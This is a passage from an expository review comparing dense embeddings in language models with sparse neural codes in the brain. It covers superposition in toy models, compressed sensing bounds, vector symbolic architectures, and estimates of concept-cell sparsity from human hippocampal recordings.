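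Cosines can also express degrees of relatedness. Adding 0.3 of the Paris direction to 0.95 of an unused one gives the Louvre a cosine of about 0.3 with Paris. Another partner of Paris, made the same way, has a cosine of about 0.09 with the Louvre (0.3 × 0.3), plus or minus some chance interference. However, a code that uses similarity to represent associations can't use all its tolerance for interference to name more concepts. At ε = 0.2, chance alone can give two unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.2, which is two-thirds of the Louvre's cosine with Paris.

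However, a readout can distinguish related concepts even when their directions are close. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates the direction that represents a feature from the *probe*, the vector a readout uses to measure it. A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, but feature directions can be close to each other. For example, if Paris is at (1, 0) and France is at (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with Paris and 0 with France. Its length is 1.25, so it amplifies noise by a quarter. The same method works on ensembles that share neurons, so this advantage isn't specific to dense codes.

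### Toy Models of Superposition

The geometry shows that the room exists, but a network might not learn to use it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, had suspected that networks do learn to use it. Elhage and colleagues then gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration.

Their networks had to squeeze a list of *n* features into *d* numbers and then recover it. Each feature *x_i* was zero with probability *S* and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compressed the list, and the same matrix, transposed, expanded it again:

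*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The column *W_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants called biases. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the loss

*L* = Σ *I_i* (*x_i* − *x*′*_i*)²,

summed over features and inputs, where *I_i* is the importance of feature *i*.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how rare they were. When all five were always active, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

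*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the smallest possible case, in which two features, each present with probability *p*, share one number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A readout with a ReLU decodes a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of *p*. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. A purely linear readout does not benefit from this rarity, and can never account for more than half the variance of either feature.

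The loss in the toy networks has the same logic. When feature *i* alone is active at full strength, its interference with feature *j* costs

*I_j* ReLU(*W_j* · *W_i* + *b_j*)².

A negative overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps, but it also shrinks the true signal. The change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

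Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature received. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions score 1/2 each. The scores clustered at a few values, each matching a geometric figure: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Several of these figures also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere would spread out. They suspected that such neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model. Correlations between features also disturb the shapes. The packing is modest too, since a square antiprism fits eight features into three dimensions, which is far from an exponential number.

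In a later, related toy model that Shi and colleagues review, features share dimensions only if their *kurtosis* is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity consists of rare large values. A feature that is usually zero and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time. In other experiments, some neurons responded to several features even when the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own, so such mixed responses are weak evidence of superposition.

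### Overlap and loss in language models

If a model packs its concepts closely, widening it should reduce the interference between them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out by how much in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, starting with toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues but with some features more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training pushed the length of each feature's direction towards zero or one.

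Under weak superposition, the networks represented only the most common features, and the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. Under strong superposition, they represented every feature, and the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*d* for a wide range of feature frequencies. The reason is geometric. However one arranges *N* directions of length 1, the largest cosine between any two is at least

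√[(*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1))],

which is close to 1/√*d* when *N* is much larger than *d*. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/*d*. The rule breaks down when a few features are far more common than the rest.

The team then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the output head, a matrix with one row per token. These models have far more tokens than dimensions, and no row had shrunk to zero, so the heads represent every token in superposition. The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/*d*, although the measurements were too noisy for the team to fit a line. The models' prediction loss on four collections of text fell as 1/*d*^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, in a fit that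 gave each combination of model family and text collection its own constant.

These results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/*d*, so that rate doesn't show that a model packs its directions efficiently. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues accept that the processing in those layers contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues note that the overlap measurements cover only the output head. Concepts in a model's middle layers might be arranged differently. If the theory is right, though, extra width mainly makes existing concepts easier to read, since a model's list of tokens doesn't grow with its width.

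### Computing with packed features

Representing a concept is easier than computing with it. A layer that receives the features "museum" and "Paris" may have to compute a new feature, "museum in Paris", and pass it on. The simplest version of this task is the logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). With 1,000 input features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

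*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same neurons can help detect many different pairs of inputs when only a few inputs are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires if at least two of them are active. A readout tests whether museum and Paris are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that receive both. A few of these neurons may fire because of other inputs, but averaging keeps the error small. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes this efficiency as reusing the same weights for unrelated calculations.

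The number of neurons needed for all pairs of *N* inputs grows only as a power of log *N*. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*N*, which is still far smaller than the number of outputs, *N*²/2. However, these growth rates describe very large networks. The first bound contains (log *N*)^8, which Shi and colleagues calculate as about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million inputs. A million inputs have 5 × 10^11 pairs, but for an error of 0.1 the bound is also multiplied by 100, so it guarantees no saving at that size unless its unstated constant is small.

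Longer calculations are harder because errors build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce these errors, and find that a network *d* neurons wide can imitate a sparse logical circuit about *d*^1.5 wide on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. With 4,096 neurons, the circuit could be about 262,000 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors and the reduction in width when more features are active.

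In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many ANDs a network can compute. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of *M* ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. Reordering the ANDs alone gives *M*! lists, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about *M* log *M* bits. In a network with a fixed number of layers, each *d* neurons wide, the number of weights is proportional to *d*². If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *M* can be at most about *d*²/log *d*. For 4,096 neurons, this is 1.4 million, ignoring the constant, compared with the 6 × 10^17 directions that fit in the same space at ε = 0.2. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit and make no errors as long as at most two inputs are active.

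The limit applies to a network design that must handle every possible list. A network built for one list can do better, so the all-pairs result of Hänni and colleagues doesn't contradict the limit. The two constructions for longer calculations also differ, at about *d*^1.5 and nearly *d*². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Adler and Shavit round the signal to 0 or 1 after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues work with approximate values. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness explains the gap, since rounding turns any error below one-half into an exact answer. They put more weight on differences in the tasks.

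Shi and colleagues still treat these as the main bounds in 2026, and much of the newer work asks whether training finds such solutions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports one of Adler and Shavit's techniques in small trained networks. In a separate experiment, a network with 50 neurons was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It seemed to handle more features than it had neurons, but a later analysis traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of features in the task. Without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained instead on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, handled all 100 features about equally well. Shi and colleagues report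 that each feature used five to seven neurons and that the outputs were about a fifth too weak.

Researchers can overestimate how much a network computes even when a readout succeeds. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. A researcher could therefore find "museum in Paris" in such a layer even if no later layer uses it.

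### Few concepts at a time

Representing exponentially many items is of little use if a model can't combine them. Olah explains the problem in terms of volume. If *n* features can combine freely, the number of combinations grows exponentially with *n*, and an embedding of *d* numbers has room for the combinations of only about *d* features. It can hold exponentially many items only if they never combine.

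Models need to combine concepts, and they seem to do it by addition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added an image model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Each concept in such a sum adds interference. At ε = 0.2, five active concepts could together make an absent sixth look fully present.

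Real inputs, however, involve few concepts at a time. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Olah's argument then favours dense codes, because combinations that almost never occur leave room for more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that if at most *k* features are active, holding every cosine below ε/*k* keeps their combined interference below ε. The number of random directions becomes exp(*d*ε²/4*k*²), which is still exponential in *d* for any fixed *k* but shrinks quickly as *k* grows. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features.

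An attacker who chooses the input can look for a small change that slightly activates many overlapping directions at once, so that their interference adds up, even if this rarely happens in ordinary text. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with as many dimensions as categories learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks on it failed.

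The reply also assumes that features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are. Some plausible features, such as whether a text is in English, would be active at almost every word. Each of these would need nearly a whole dimension to itself, and the exponential count would apply only to the rest.

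## The case that the two codes have the same capacity

A dense embedding can represent a million features as directions in a few thousand dimensions, but only if few of them are active at once. That condition is a form of sparsity, and it supports the view that the two codes are equivalent, because a dense embedding is a sparse list of active features compressed into fewer dimensions. Both codes would then have the same fixed limit on how many patterns they can distinguish, and neither could represent more without losing something else.

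Capacity here means the simultaneous load.

### One budget of patterns

The idea of a fixed budget comes from Olah's argument that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A code of *m* bits has 2^*m* patterns, which can represent either *m* yes-or-no features that combine freely or about 2^*m* features that never occur together.

Twenty bits, for example, give 1,048,576 patterns. The number of features they can represent depends on how many may be active at once:

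| Most features active at once | Features that 20 bits can represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,447 |
| 3 | 184 |
| 5 | 42 |
| any number | 20 |

The rows between the extremes show how many more features a code can represent with a limit on combinations. On this account, a code has to trade generalising to new combinations against representing more features than there are neurons, although people often credit distributed codes with both.

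Any code needs the same number of bits to specify which *k* of *n* concepts are active, whether or not its units are mostly silent. That number is log₂ C(*n*, *k*), which is roughly *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) + 1.44*k* when *k* is much smaller than *n*. With a million possible concepts, 4,096 binary units can therefore distinguish every set of up to 313 concepts, and no code or readout can raise that limit.

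The two codes have equal capacity per bit, but not per unit. An entry in an embedding is a number with several bits of precision, so 4,096 entries nominally hold more bits than 4,096 neurons that are either on or off. Real neurons also vary their firing rates, and noise limits how finely a readout can distinguish the values in either system.

### Why the squeeze is reversible

Compressing a list of a million numbers into a vector of 4,096 normally loses information, because infinitely many lists produce the same vector. For example, three features in two dimensions could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could then mean that the third feature is fully active, or that the first is active at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. If only one feature can be active at a time, the active feature must be the third.

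The same reasoning works in general. Let a matrix *A* turn a list *z* of feature strengths into the vector *Az*. If two lists give the same vector, *A* turns the difference between them into zero. When each list has at most *k* nonzero entries, the difference has at most 2*k*. So *A* keeps all such lists apart as long as it never turns a list with 1 to 2*k* nonzero entries into zero. To cope with noise, the theory asks for slightly more, namely that

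‖*Av*‖ ≥ α‖*v*‖

for every list *v* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries, where the bars denote length and α is a positive constant. Lists that differ a lot then can't land close together. Without a limit on the number of active features, no such matrix could exist, because a matrix with more columns than rows always turns some lists into zero.

*Compressed sensing* is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of recovery. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, its central result is that *k* active features out of *n* need only *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, up to a constant factor. The recovery procedure finds the list whose entries have the smallest total size among all lists that could have produced the vector. In the two-dimensional example, it picks the third feature alone, which has a total of 1, over the other two together, which have a total of 1.4.

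The expression *k* log(*n*/*k*) has the same form as the number of bits needed to specify which features are active. This is the best evidence that the two codes have the same capacity. In practice, capacity also depends on the constant that multiplies the expression. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, a constant of 1 would allow about 545 active features, and a constant of 2 would allow only about 247.

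This procedure decodes all the features together. A linear readout tests each feature separately and needs more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that for a linear readout to work on every possible set of *k* features, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as *k*². Adding a threshold to each readout, as a neuron might, doesn't remove this requirement.

In a trained network, nobody knows the matrix *A* in advance. Klindt and colleagues propose estimating it by *sparse coding*, which looks for lists *z* and a matrix of directions Θ that make

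‖*y* − Θ*z*‖² + λ Σ|*z_i*|

as small as possible for the network's vectors *y*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises long lists, with λ setting the balance. The method alternates between finding the best list for each vector and adjusting the directions. This is slow, so interpretability researchers usually train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that produces the list in a single pass. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such a simple encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest that this may be one reason why autoencoders do not always find the same features in different models. Their own argument also has a gap, which they acknowledge. The theorem they use to explain why networks represent features linearly assumes as many dimensions as features, whereas superposition requires fewer.

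Calling an embedding a sparse list is informative only if it can't be rewritten as many different lists. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a limit on such rewriting. If a sparse list exists and its features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller set of features that reproduces the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could coin the word "sidewalktree", but they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. With the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk", they would need only "tree".

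If the theory is right, autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. To test this, the team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders reappeared in every larger size. When autoencoders were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of their features matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard method that doesn't look for sparse lists. This much agreement would be surprising if the lists were arbitrary. However, many features did not match, so the evidence doesn't establish that a model's whole vector is a sparse list.

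### A hundred concepts at once

*Vector symbolic architectures* build data structures out of vectors with thousands of entries, and have dense and sparse versions. Each symbol starts as a random vector. *Bundling* merges several vectors into one that resembles them all, and *binding* attaches a value to a role. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020), which covers eleven such systems, gives the example of a record for the USA that bundles three bound pairs: name with USA, currency with dollar, and capital with Washington DC.

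Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, describe dense and sparse bundles in one framework. They write a set of active concepts as a long list with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everything else. Multiplying this list by a matrix of random signs gives the dense bundle. Multiplying it by a matrix of mostly zeros, and replacing every result above 1 with 1, gives the sparse bundle. Computer scientists call the sparse bundle a *Bloom filter*, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. Sparse ensemble codes and dense embeddings therefore both compress this list, which is a much longer local code with one entry per concept.

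The following worked example, which is not a published result, compares the two codes on 4,096 units with a million possible concepts. It assumes that every concept has a random code and that the active concepts are chosen at random.

In the dense version, each concept is a vector of 4,096 entries, each +1/64 or −1/64, and the network adds the vectors of the *k* active concepts. The readout takes the inner product of the sum with a concept's vector and counts the concept as present if the result is above one half. An active concept scores about 1. An absent one scores only interference, which is a sum of *kd* random terms of size 1/*d*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this exceeds one half is at most exp(−*d*/8*k*). Across *n* concepts, the expected number of false matches is therefore below

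*n* exp(−*d*/8*k*),

which reaches 1 when

*k* = *d*/(8 ln *n*) = 4,096/(8 × 13.8) ≈ 37.

In the sparse version, each concept has 41 active units, 1 per cent of the total. A unit in the merged pattern is on if any active concept uses it (the logical OR), and the readout counts a concept as present if all 41 of its units are on. The formula that Ahmad and Hawkins use for merged patterns gives the chance of a false match with 100 concepts active:

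(1 − (1 − 41/4,096)^100)^41 ≈ 0.634^41 ≈ 7.9 × 10^−9.

Multiplied by a million concepts, this is 0.008 expected false matches. For the dense code, the table uses the normal approximation, which is more accurate than Hoeffding's bound:

| Concepts active | False matches, dense sum | False matches, sparse OR |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.07 | practically none |
| 100 | about 690 | 0.008 |
| 124 | about 2,000 | 1 |
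| 200 | about 11,800 | about 2,800 |

The dense code reaches one expected false match at about 45 concepts, slightly more than the bound of 37 suggests, and the sparse code reaches it at about 124. With these readouts, the sparse code handles nearly three times as many concepts.

The two limits nevertheless grow in the same way. The best ensemble size for the sparse code is about 20 units. At that size, 142 concepts turn on half of all units, and an absent concept has a (1/2)^20 chance of matching, or about one in a million. In general, the limit is about 0.48*d*/ln *n* for the sparse code and 0.125*d*/ln *n* for the dense sum, so doubling the number of units doubles both. A theorem by Clarkson and colleagues gives the same scaling for dense sums, with the sufficient number of units proportional to the size of the set times the logarithm of the number of tests.

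Neither limit covers the worst case. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is likely to be about 0.12, so the interference is certain to stay below one half only with four or fewer active concepts. In the sparse code, an adversary can easily make an absent concept look present by activating, for each of its 41 units, another concept that uses that unit. Real thoughts and texts combine related concepts, whose codes overlap more than random ones do, so the usable load probably lies between the worst case and the two limits.

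### What a better readout recovers

The dense sum contains more information than the inner product extracts. With 37 concepts active, each entry of the sum (ignoring the scale of 1/64) is a whole number between −37 and 37, while each unit of the sparse pattern is only on or off. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) found that the usual inner-product readout of a dense sum gave a noisy estimate of the active features, and that compressed sensing recovered them almost perfectly. But compressed sensing has to decode the whole list at once, and it fails abruptly when too many features are active, whereas the inner product degrades gradually.

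In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoding methods on the same dense code to measure how much the readout matters. They represented each symbol by a random vector of 500 entries, each +1 or −1. To store a random sequence of symbols, they rearranged the entries of each symbol's vector to mark its position, then added the vectors together. Several of the decoding methods use *explaining away*, in which the decoder subtracts a symbol's vector from the sum once it has identified the symbol, so that the vector no longer interferes with decoding the rest. Subtracting a wrong guess adds interference, so some methods subtract only the most confident guess at each step.

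The best methods combined explaining away with compressed sensing. For an alphabet of five symbols, they recovered 1.40 bits per dimension, compared with 1.20 in earlier work. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, they raised the rate from 0.60 to 1.26 bits per dimension, or from about 45 to 95 symbols' worth of information in 500 dimensions. In the worked example, naming 37 active concepts out of a million takes 594 bits, or about 0.15 bits per unit of the dense code. Naming 100 takes 1,468 bits, or 0.36 per unit. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a large gap between readouts makes it hard to attribute the threefold gap in the table to density itself.

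The better methods needed several orders of magnitude more operations than the inner product. They also lost much of their advantage when Kleyko and colleagues added strong noise or stored each entry at very low precision.

### Binding in dense and sparse codes

Merging alone doesn't solve the binding problem, because a merged set doesn't show whether Washington is the capital or the name. Dense architectures solve it by multiplying vectors entry by entry. If "currency" and "dollar" are both vectors of +1s and −1s, their product resembles neither. Multiplying the product by "currency" again returns "dollar", because each entry of "currency" multiplied by itself gives +1. A single vector can therefore store typed relations, which overlap alone can't represent.

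Frady and colleagues worked out what this multiplication does to the sparse lists encoded by two dense vectors. If each list has *M* entries, of which *K* are active, the product is a compressed version of a table of all *M*² pairs, of which *K*² are active. Compressed sensing can recover the table from the product if the vectors are long enough, so the two codes remain equivalent after binding. In their simulations, about 40 dimensions were enough to recover the individual lists, but the table of pairs needed about 140.

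Multiplying entry by entry doesn't suit sparse patterns, because two random patterns share few active units and the product is nearly empty. Frady and colleagues tested a method that samples pairs of active units instead, which keeps the result sparse but loses some information. Binding loses no information in a more restricted code, the *sparse block-code*, which divides the units into blocks with exactly one active unit each. To bind two patterns, one adds the positions of their active units within each block, wrapping round to zero at the end of the block. In a block of ten, positions 7 and 5 give 12, which wraps round to 2. Subtracting 5 and wrapping round again gives back 7.

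The restriction reduces the number of possible patterns. With 4,096 units and 64 active, an unrestricted sparse code has about 2^471 patterns, while a block-code has 2^384. Reliable binding seems worth that loss. Frady and colleagues mention competition among sensory neurons as a possible biological counterpart of the blocks, but this does not show that the human hippocampus has any such structure.

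### Two bridges between brains and language models

The results so far concern artificial codes with random vectors. Two studies connect models of the brain with language technology more directly.

A language model uses *attention* to draw on other words in a text. The model computes a *query* vector for the current word, and a *key* and a *value* vector for each word it can draw on. It then averages the values, weighting each in proportion to exp(β × key · query), where a larger constant β gives the closest matches a greater share of the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that this operation closely resembles a model of memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988.

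In Kanerva's model, each memory has a binary address and a content, and each neuron has a fixed address. Storing a memory adds its content to every neuron whose address differs from the memory's in at most a set number of places. Recall averages the contents of all neurons within the same distance of a query. Memories closer to the query get more weight because they share more neurons with it, and the number of shared neurons falls roughly exponentially with distance. The resulting weights are almost the same as those in attention if the keys and queries have a standard length and β has a suitable value. Bricken and Pehlevan report that trained GPT-2 models satisfy these conditions.

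The word "sparse" in the name of Kanerva's model is misleading here, because it refers to the small number of neurons compared with the number of possible addresses. The addresses themselves are dense, with ones in about half their places. But a query reaches only a small fraction of the neurons. With 64-bit addresses and a distance of 11, which are among the settings Bricken and Pehlevan consider, it reaches about one in 20 million of all possible addresses. One memory system can thus use a dense code for its addresses and a very sparse one for its neurons. In a transformer, however, those neurons appear only in the mathematical comparison, and the anatomical match that Bricken and Pehlevan describe is with the cerebellum, not with the hippocampal region where researchers find concept cells.

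Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, start from the hippocampal region itself. Their model uses a quantity that measures how much more often one state follows another within a short time than chance would predict. If the states are places, an animal can use this quantity to judge how promising its current position is for reaching a goal. If the states are words, it closely corresponds to the statistic behind many word embeddings. They computed it for 9,376 words, using Wikipedia text containing 124 million words and symbols, then compressed the resulting table into 300 non-negative numbers per word.

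Many of the 300 units responded most strongly to words for one kind of thing, such as games or presidents, much as concept cells do. The vectors performed about as well as standard embeddings at matching human judgements of word similarity and at completing analogies, but they encoded relations differently. Subtracting the vector for Germany from the vector for Berlin and adding the result to the vector for France gives a vector close to the one for Paris. In this model, changing only the two units with the largest differences, roughly a "country" unit and a "capital" unit, worked about as well as changing all 300. Standard embeddings performed much worse when only two units were changed.

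This is good evidence that very different-looking codes can hold similar information. The units were selective, but the code was not sparse, since even the largest entry of a word's vector averaged only about 5 per cent of the total. Finding a neuron that responds to one kind of concept therefore doesn't by itself show that the brain uses a sparse code. The model shows what a brain could do with word statistics, but Haga and colleagues did not fit it to recordings of individual human neurons.

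### Equal information, unequal use

The main objection is that a brain or a model has to use its codes, and codes with the same information can differ greatly in how much computation they require. In the worked example, checking one concept takes 4,096 multiplications with the dense code and reading 41 units with the sparse one. Checking all million concepts takes about 4 billion steps with the dense code and 41 million with the sparse one. A language model doesn't check them all, however. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons, so that layer must do something other than extract every feature one by one.

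The sparse code saves less energy as it represents more concepts at once. A single concept activates 1 per cent of its units, and silent neurons use little energy. But a hundred concepts activate 63 per cent of the units, so the code is no longer sparse at the load where the table shows its advantage. If energy limited activity to 5 per cent of the units, the code could represent only five concepts at once with ensembles of 41 units. Some sparse architectures keep activity low by turning off units in the merged pattern, including some that a readout needs. A brain therefore can't run a sparse code at its highest simultaneous load and also keep its energy use low.

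Noise also reduces the load. If four of a concept's 41 units fail to fire, the readout has to accept a match on 37. With 100 concepts active, this raises the expected number of false matches from 0.008 to about 106, but with 50 active, the number stays far below one. Losing a tenth of the units in the dense code only lowers its limit from 37 active concepts to about 33, if the readout adjusts for the loss. The sparse code is therefore fragile near its limit but very robust far below it. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016) gives a more biological example, in which a stretch of a neuron's input branch combines ten patterns from a population of 20,000 cells with 100 active at a time. It has 25 connections for each pattern and responds when 15 are active. Ten of the 25 can therefore fail, yet a random pattern triggers a false response less than once in 10^11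 tries.

Codes can also differ in how easily people can interpret them. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study that compared sparse and dense word vectors derived from similar statistics. Both predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of how well people could interpret individual dimensions, precision was 92 per cent for the sparse vectors and 46 per cent for the dense ones.

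Differences in learning are harder to assess. If a relation such as "capital of" depends on two units, a learner has few connections to adjust, whereas a relation spread over 300 units may require many small changes. This would fit how quickly the patients studied by Ison and colleagues learned new pairs. But Haga and colleagues measured only how few units had to change, not how many examples a learner would need. A dense network can also learn a single direction for "capital of" and apply it to every country.

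## What recordings from human neurons show about the brain's code

All three positions assume that the brain represents concepts by sparse ensembles that share neurons. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes in or near the hippocampus, and it is mixed. When patients look at pictures, a few neurons respond strongly to a few of the pictures and the rest stay quiet. But neurons respond to a wide range of unrelated words when patients listen to stories, and the pattern across many neurons resembles a language model's embedding.

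### Where 0.23 per cent comes from

The sparsity that Gastaldi and colleagues use comes from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), which analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. In an average session, the electrodes recorded 42 units while the patient saw 88 pictures. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least twice between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its firing rose more than five standard deviations above baseline.

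Nobody can show a neuron everything its owner knows, so the sparsity has to be inferred. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability density of its sparsity *a* becomes

(*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*).

For a neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at zero but has a mean of about 1 per cent. Testing 100 pictures therefore isn't enough to distinguish a neuron that responds to one concept in 500 from one that responds to one in a million. Pooling the units helps, because 42 units and 88 pictures give 3,696 chances to observe a response. The team calculated one curve per session and averaged the 34 curves.

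The average curve is lopsided, with a peak at 0.23 per cent and a mean of 0.54 per cent. Waydo and colleagues treat the mean as their best estimate and put the likely range at 0.2 to 1 per cent. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the mean rises to 1.2 per cent. Gastaldi and colleagues used the peak value, which is near the bottom of the likely range. Using the mean of 0.54 per cent instead would reduce the number of concepts that could fit without sharing neurons from 434 to 185, so their choice doesn't weaken the case for sharing.

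Recordings miss silent cells, which raises the estimate of sparsity. A four-wire electrode in the hippocampus is within range of 120 to 140 neurons, but researchers usually identify only one to five units from it. If the others belong to ensembles for concepts that nobody showed the patient, the true sparsity could be many times lower. The choice of pictures also raises the estimate, because patients saw relatives, celebrities and landmarks they knew well. Waydo and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound. They also considered that it could be too low if some recorded cells had no role in representing objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the mean to 0.9 per cent.

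### A busy minority and a nearly silent majority

One of their checks went less well than they suggest. If every neuron had a sparsity of 0.54 per cent, about 16 units in a typical session should have responded to at least one picture. On average only 8 did, although the number of pictures that drew a response (16.4) was close to the expected 17.9. Some neurons must have responded to far more pictures than others.

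Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this on later recordings from Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*. The recordings include 1,194 units from the hippocampus, and patients saw 97 pictures on average. The table compares the counts with the predictions of two models, calculated from the rounded values that Magyar and Collins fitted:

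| Pictures a unit responded to | Units recorded | Same sparsity for all | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 234 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The single-sparsity model, with a sparsity of 0.26 per cent, predicts too many units with one response and almost none with three or more. Its misfit score was 510, compared with about 4 expected for a good model. The two-population model gives 6 per cent of the units a sparsity of 2.6 per cent and the other 94 per cent a sparsity of 0.1 per cent. Its score was 2.3, compared with about 2 expected. It also fitted the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input, but fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly.

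After allowing for units that contain more than one neuron, Magyar and Collins estimate that the busy minority makes up 4 per cent of neurons and has a sparsity of 2.4 per cent, while the majority has a sparsity of 0.06 per cent. The two groups need not be different types of cell, since some quiet cells might become busy and some busy ones quiet if the stimuli were music instead of famous faces.

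The model also explains why published figures differ so much. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that units responded to an average of 1–3 per cent of pictures. In the hippocampal data, the 175 units that responded to any picture responded to 1.8 per cent of them on average, while the average over all 1,194 units was 0.26 per cent.

Magyar and Collins don't draw this conclusion, but their unit-level figures imply that the overlap between associated concepts is less far above chance than a uniform model suggests. An average concept activates about 0.25 per cent of units, and three-fifths of those come from the busy 6 per cent. Because two unrelated concepts draw on the same small group, they would share about 1.7 per cent of their ensembles by chance, compared with 0.25 per cent if all units were alike. The 4–5 per cent that associated concepts share is therefore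 less than three times chance, rather than nearly twenty times as in the uniform model. Silent cells wouldn't change the lower ratio, because a cell that belongs to no ensemble can't be shared.

### How many concepts a neuron belongs to

Magyar and Collins connect sparsity to the number of concepts a person knows:

sparsity = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts.

Each cell belongs to a fraction of all the ensembles. If a picture activates several concepts, the cell's chance of responding is roughly that fraction multiplied by the number of active concepts, as long as the result is much less than one.

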